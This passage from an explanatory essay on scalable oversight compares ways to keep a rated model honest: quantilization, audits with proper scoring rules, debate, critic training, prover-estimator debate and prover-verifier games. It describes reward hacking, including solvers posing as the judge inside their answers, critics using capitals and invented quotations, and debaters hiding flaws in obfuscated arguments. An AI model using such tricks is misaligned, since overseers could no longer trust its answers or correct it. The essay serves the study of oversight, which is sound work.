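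p₀(a) × e^(r(a)/β),

where p₀(a) is the original model's probability for a, and r(a) is the parent's rating. An answer rated one point above another gains on it by a factor of e^(1/β) and then stops gaining.

Without a penalty, a tidy report rated 8 eventually replaces an equally accurate plain one rated 7.9. With the penalty, if both start at 50% and β is 1, the tidy report rises only to 52.5%. If the ratings are 8 and 6, it rises to 88%, so a strong preference still causes much of the harm it would cause without the penalty. The penalty also limits good changes. If X gives a correct answer 1% of the time and the parent rates that answer two points above the others, its share rises to only 7%.

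In a comment on William_S's post, Wei Dai suggested quantilization instead. A quantilizer ranks the answers X might give and picks one at random from the top fraction q, say the top 10%. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed this as a safer alternative to maximization in a paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. Her motivating example was a system that maximizes its stock market winnings without regard for whether it causes a crash.

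A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of X's answers, so no answer becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was before. On average, its answers therefore do at most 1/q times as much harm as X's ordinary answers, however badly the parent misjudges them. A maximizer has no such limit, because it can give an answer that X would almost never have given.

To see the drawback, suppose again that one answer in a thousand is wrong but looks better than any correct one, and that the parent scores the other answers by 0.6 × quality + 0.8 × polish.

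| How the parent chooses | Chance of the misleading answer | Average quality otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| One answer at random | 0.1% | 0 |
| At random from the top 10% | 1% | 1.06 |
| At random from the top 1% | 10% | 1.62 |
| Best of 1,000 | 63% | 1.94 |

Choosing from the top 10% gives up nearly half of the gain in quality from choosing the best of 1,000. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how bad the misleading answer is. If its quality is −5, the overall average quality is 1.00 for the top 10%, 0.96 for the top 1% and −2.4 for the best of 1,000.

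Quantilization protects against rare exploits much better than against common habits. If half of X's reports already sound confident and the parent always ranks those first, everything in the top 10% sounds confident. This is consistent with quantilization's guarantee, which is only that no report becomes more than ten times as likely.

The protection also weakens with each round if X trains on the selected answers and the next round samples from the new X. With q at 10%, the misleading answer could rise from 0.1% of X's answers to 1%, then 10%, then 100% after three rounds. The designer can prevent this by always ranking answers from the original model, but then X can never improve much on what that model occasionally writes.

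### A harder test for the parent

William_S hopes that an evaluator can examine each new candidate more thoroughly than the last. This assumes that for every misleading answer, there is some finite amount of computing power beyond which any evaluator would reject it.

Even if he is right, the effort required depends heavily on how fast the risk of being fooled must fall from one candidate to the next. Suppose that halving the risk takes twice the effort. If the risk halves with each candidate, the twentieth takes about 524,000 times as much effort as the first. If the risk for the nth candidate is instead 1/n² of the initial risk, the total risk stays below 1.65 times the initial risk, and the twentieth candidate takes 400 times as much effort as the first. But the thousandth still takes a million times as much. It is also doubtful that a parent who can't interpret configuration files could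 halve the risk by doubling the effort.

He also hoped that the evaluator could reject many good answers to avoid accepting a bad one. Suppose 10 of 100 router reports are wrong, and the parent demands evidence that 30% of the right reports and 2% of the wrong ones can supply. She accepts 27 right reports and, on average, 0.2 wrong ones. She rejects 63 right reports, but less than 1% of what she accepts is wrong.

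This works only if wrong reports are less likely than right ones to pass the stricter test. Suppose she instead requires reports to sound more convincing, and 27 right reports and 5 polished wrong ones pass. Then 16% of the reports she accepts are wrong, compared with 10% if she had accepted everything.

Christiano has tried to define how much a parent would have to know for its judgments to be safe. He calls a question-answering system "ascription universal" if, for any computation C, the system is better informed than C when it can use C or has slightly more resources. A child is one such computation, and its beliefs include any that an observer could reasonably attribute to it, even if it never states them. For example, a child might report that all forty routers are safe while its internal calculations mark router 12 as suspicious. The parent would have to be at least as well informed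 as the child, including about router 12.

To define "better informed", Christiano takes the viewpoint of an observer with expectations E. If E¹ stands for the parent's expectations and E² for the child's, the requirement is

E[X | Φ(E¹, E²)] = E[E¹[X] | Φ(E¹, E²)]

for every bounded quantity X and every simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs. Suppose the observer learns that the parent considers router 12 90% likely to be safe and that the child considers it 40% likely. The observer should still say 90%. That is only reasonable if the parent has already taken into account whatever led the child to 40%.

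With a parent like this, a child could not expect to gain by hiding what it knows. Christiano believes the safety of iterated amplification largely depends on whether HCH is universal in this sense. But he considers the definition preliminary, and it doesn't explain how to build such a parent. Whether a parent meets the definition also depends on the observer, since a parent who lacks a fact the observer knows can fail. A child may still fool the parent occasionally through a lucky guess. Limiting humans to short messages, as Christiano proposed to protect against attacks, also makes universality harder to achieve.

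### Random audits

With audits, the parent has to do less. The designer picks a few sub-answers at random and has the tree break each of those questions all the way down into pieces that are easy to check. She then rewards X according to what the audit finds.

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano explain that random checks can establish that an argument is sound only if it is small enough that a random search would find a single flaw, or robust enough that it fails only if it has many. Suppose one flawed step in a 1,000-step argument is enough to make its conclusion false. Checking 20 steps at random would find a lone flaw 2% of the time. If the conclusion could be false only with at least 100 flawed steps, 20 checks would find at least one of them about 88% of the time. "Most of the routers are safe" is more robust than "all the routers are safe," which a single unsafe router would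 make false.

Audits can also reward a child for stating its confidence honestly, but this depends on how the stated confidence is scored. In an example from Barnes and Christiano, a claim is 98% likely to be true. An honest debater says 98%, and a dishonest one says 99.99%. If the win goes to the debater whose number was closer to the outcome, the dishonest one wins 98% of the time.

A proper scoring rule fixes this by making the true probability the best one to report. One such rule scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The honest debater then averages

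0.98 × ln 0.98 + 0.02 × ln 0.02 = −0.098,

while the dishonest one averages −0.184. The rare mistake at 99.99% costs more than all the small gains.

For a child in approval training, audits compete with the parent's liking for confidence. Suppose that a report with stated confidence c earns a bonus of g × c from the parent. The designer audits a share α of reports and subtracts S × (c − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the report was right and 0 if it was wrong. If the report is right with probability p, the child earns the most on average by stating

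c = p + g/(2αS).

With a bonus of 1, S at 100 and 5% of reports audited, a child that is 70% sure will report 80%. Doubling the audit rate reduces this to 75%. If the designer drops the bonus and rewards only audited reports, 70% is the best answer at any audit rate, but with 5% audited, X learns from only one report in twenty.

Audits add many questions in deep trees. In the earlier tree with 59,049 nodes at the bottom, auditing one answer in twenty adds almost 3,000 bottom-level questions for each final answer. The results also depend on who answers those questions. If copies of X answer them and parents can't check the replies, the audit may repeat the mistakes it was meant to find.

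### Adding an opponent

In approval training, the parent may see only the child's argument. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, which trains a second model with the opposite incentive. The two models argue before a judge in a zero-sum game. If a router report leaves out the passwords, the opponent can win by pointing this out, and the judge only has to check that one claim.

Khan and colleagues (2024) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer assigned at random. The models had information the judges lacked. Debate helped the judges, and more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts. This is encouraging because training tends to make models more persuasive.

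However, consultancy is easy to beat, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, point out that beating it shows little more than that hearing both sides is better than often hearing only the wrong one. They also criticize judge accuracy as a measure, because a judge who believes a usually truthful model will be accurate but gives the model no reason to stay truthful.

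They propose measuring how much more a model earns by arguing for the truth. Let p₁ be the probability that the judge gives the true answer after a model argues for it, and p₀ the probability it gives the false answer after a model argues for that. The agent score difference is

log p₁ − log p₀.

If p₁ is 0.8 and p₀ is 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. It would be zero if lies were just as convincing as the truth.

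In a small experiment with 100 school mathematics problems, GPT-4o-mini judged stronger models from 2024. The researchers used a squared-error version of the measure, which has a maximum of 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, depending on its format. A single argument, which resembles approval training, scored 1.23, about the same as a judge that ignored the model and used its own opinion (1.24). Consultancy scored only 0.28 to 0.37. It differed from the single argument mainly in letting the judge ask the consultant questions, which apparently made the judge easier to mislead. A parent that sends follow-up questions to the child it is checking may have the same problem.

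Letting the judge check facts can also backfire if it can only check a few. In a small experiment, two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated questions about fictional countries. The judge had not read the countries' descriptions but could ask another model whether they supported a claim. With no checks, a judge of the same size as the debaters sided with the dishonest debater in 1.9% of debates. This rose to 8.8% with one check and 9.4% with two, then fell to 5.3% with five. In a much smaller sample with twenty checks, the judge made no mistakes. An 8-billion-parameter judge also did worse with one, two or five checks than with none.

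Sometimes the checking model rejected a basically correct claim because it included an unsupported detail. At other times, the judge confirmed a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater and then trusted the rest of that debater's argument. Similarly, a parent that confirms one firmware version might trust a report that never mentions the passwords.

Results from later debate experiments are mostly encouraging but depend on the judge. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) finds that debate beats consultancy when the judge is above a certain level of ability, for example when Gemini 3 Flash judges Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) shows that training can make debaters more useful to a judge. But for a question-answering tree, whether debate improves the answers themselves matters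 more.

### Training against a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class both to solve competition-style mathematics problems and to criticize its own solutions. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. It voted eight times on whether each final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

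Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell as the reward kept rising. Adding a critic raised the peak to 74.7%, and accuracy stayed close to that. Training directly on the answer key reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

The solver that trained without a critic learned to pose as the judge or the critic in comments within its solutions. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions less than a third of the way through training. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The solver that trained with a critic still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed, but it did not develop the same tricks.

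The critic developed tricks of its own, such as bold type, capital letters and demands that the judge reject the solution. In early runs without a word limit, critiques grew longer and the critic won almost every debate. The researchers therefore capped critiques at between 50 and 150 words, but did not apply this limit to hidden reasoning. The cap may prevent the critic from explaining subtle errors.

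Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, would accept some dishonesty from the critic, which they compare to a defence attorney who argues a case regardless of guilt. After training, they keep only the solver's first answer, so the critic matters only for its effect on that answer. A tree could do the same, using critics to attack sub-answers during training and removing them afterwards. But the critiques would then be under pressure to look good, and a judge who is fooled by them will reward the wrong sub-answers.

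When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words, the critic often invented quotations. Letting the solver respond made the judge more reliable, and accuracy nearly matched that of the stronger judge with a single critique. The critic also had to learn alongside the solver, because critics that did not train worked no better than having no critic in preliminary tests.

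These results come from problems with definite answers. Kenton and colleagues warn that plausible but wrong arguments may be harder to detect in subjective areas. They also describe concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, in which answers became more accurate while the critic increasingly fooled the judge with baseless criticism. So a critic can improve a child's answers while making the judge less reliable.

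### Flaws that neither side can find

Debate relies on the opponent being able to point to a mistake. In experiments with people, Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument that both sides know is wrong but in which neither can find the flaw. They call this an obfuscated argument.

Suppose traffic records prove that one of forty routers leaks data, but nobody can tell which. A dishonest child makes forty separate claims, each that a particular router is safe. Its opponent knows that one claim is false, but if it has to pick one to challenge, it will probably pick a true one. The judge checks that claim, finds it correct, and may believe the child.

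Barnes and Christiano describe a general way for a debater to defend a false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, then argues for both "A" and "A implies F". If A is true, the second claim is false, and if A is false, the first one is. The debater can split each claim in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and only one is false.

An honest argument can look very similar. In their debates about physics problems, honest debaters also needed long chains of claims, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a single step, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably unreasonable. Less than half of one honest argument took up about thirty nodes. Barnes commented that question-answering trees have the same problem when a parent splits a question into parts that the model can't answer. A tree that does this and gets the wrong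 answer may look just like one that splits the question well, unless someone expands the whole tree.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a form of debate in which the opponent does not have to find the flaw. A prover splits a claim into smaller ones, and an estimator gives a probability for each. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it considers too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. In the last round, a human judges a claim simple enough to check. The prover's reward depends on how far off the estimator was and on whether the prover was right about the direction of the error.

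In the example with the leak, the estimator can give each router a 1/40 chance of being unsafe. Whichever router the prover picks is almost certainly safe, so the estimator's error is only 2.5 percentage points and the prover gains very little. If the prover repeats the trick with forty smaller claims, the error shrinks to about 1/1,600. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, in general, an estimator can avoid losing to a dishonest prover without using too much more computation than the prover.

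The protocol also rejects some honest arguments. An honest prover is sure of winning only if its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts create only limited doubt about the conclusion. If each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρε. For example, if two thirds of studies support a drug, overturning a quarter of those studies at random would remove the majority, so ρ is 4. For the claim that all forty routers are safe, ρ is 40, because if exactly one router is unsafe and each is equally likely to be the one, each part has a 1/40 chance of being wrong but the conclusion is certainly wrong. An argument that only needs most of the routers to be safe is much more stable.

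The guarantees are weak when arguments are deep or unstable. An honest prover can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth, which is 1/4,096 when ρ is 4 and d is 5. The bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims in each split. That factor is 512 for three claims but over a billion for ten, so a designer would have to split forty routers into small groups. A July 2026 revision of the paper corrected an error in the main theorem, which had relied on a different definition of stability.

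A proof that honesty is the best strategy does not guarantee that training will find it. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover and an estimator that both started from a model with about one billion parameters. The task was to answer questions about long passages, and stronger models checked the final claims. Although the training penalized the prover for moving away from its starting point, the models learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative exchanges. They argue that small size was not the only cause, since the proofs assume that each player can find nearly the best response to the other. The experiment is still weak evidence about what capable models would do, because the models it used were so small.

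### Changing what the rater sees

A surface feature can't affect a rating if every answer has it or if the rater can't see it. The simplest approach is a fixed format. For each router, the child might have to give the firmware version, a pointer to the configuration file, and "yes" or "no" for whether it checked the passwords. Headings and confident prose then offer no advantage, and the parent will notice if the child says nothing about the passwords, although the child can still write "yes" without having checked them.

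A format helps if it asks for information that the parent can use, but neither a tidy layout nor a comparison between answers is safe by default. Kenton and colleagues had their solver write numbered steps with length limits, but accuracy peaked lower than without this format and then fell quickly. They suspect the format took effort away from the mathematics. When they showed the judge two solutions at once, the solver exploited the judge even faster because the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness.

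A developer can also have another model rewrite every answer in the same plain style before anyone rates it. In the earlier example, the best-looking of 16 answers had an average quality of 1.06. If rewriting reduces the weight on polish from 0.8 to 0.2 without changing quality, the average rises to 1.68, close to the 1.77 that a perfect judge would achieve. In practice, the rewriting model may drop a caveat or hide a gap in the reasoning, and it can't add information that the child left out.

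Instead of rewriting answers, a developer can correct the ratings. Suppose that equally good reports get 0.3 points more for every additional 100 words. A 600-word report with a rating of 8 then has an adjusted rating of 6.8 relative to a 200-word report rated 7.2, so the shorter one wins. When raters choose between two answers instead of scoring them, the developer can use

log-odds that A wins = quality(A) − quality(B) + β × (length(A) − length(B)),

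with further terms for headings, bold type or confident wording. She estimates all the terms from the raters' choices, then uses only the quality terms to train X.

The correction depends on an accurate estimate of β. If longer reports are better because they cover more routers, ordinary ratings will make length look more valuable than it is, and subtracting its effect will penalize thoroughness. Estimating β from pairs with the same content in different styles, like those Soumik used, avoids this problem. The correction also covers only the features the developer thought of, and the earlier evidence on length corrections suggests that training may exploit others instead. As X's style changes, an estimate from old answers may become inaccurate, so the developer has to repeat it.

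If X still hedges its doubtful answers, hiding confident wording from the parent that uses them would discard useful information. A developer can instead hide the wording from the judge whose ratings train X and still show it to the parent. X then gets no extra reward for sounding confident, so training doesn't discourage hedging. To make the wording a more reliable sign of doubt than it was at the start, the developer would still need audits or another source of correct answers.

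When correct answers are available, prover–verifier training can teach a model to write answers that a weaker model, the verifier, can check. The verifier learns from the answer key to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A helpful prover earns reward when the verifier accepts its right answers, and a sneaky prover earns reward when the verifier accepts its wrong ones. The verifier then trains on examples from both, so a style of argument that works equally well for wrong answers should lose its value. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention work in this area by Kirchner and colleagues (2024) on making models' outputs easier to follow.

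Training the verifier along with the prover may be important. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues gave their critic access to the answer key during training. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing a fixed judge of the correct verdict. They suggest that the judge was too hard to sway or its feedback too noisy. A verifier that learns from its mistakes might respond better to good arguments.

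For the routers, a developer could create an answer key by planting faults in test networks. The verifier would learn to recognize reports that miss those faults, and the prover would learn to include the evidence the verifier needs to do so. But if none of the planted faults involved passwords, a report that never mentions passwords could still pass.
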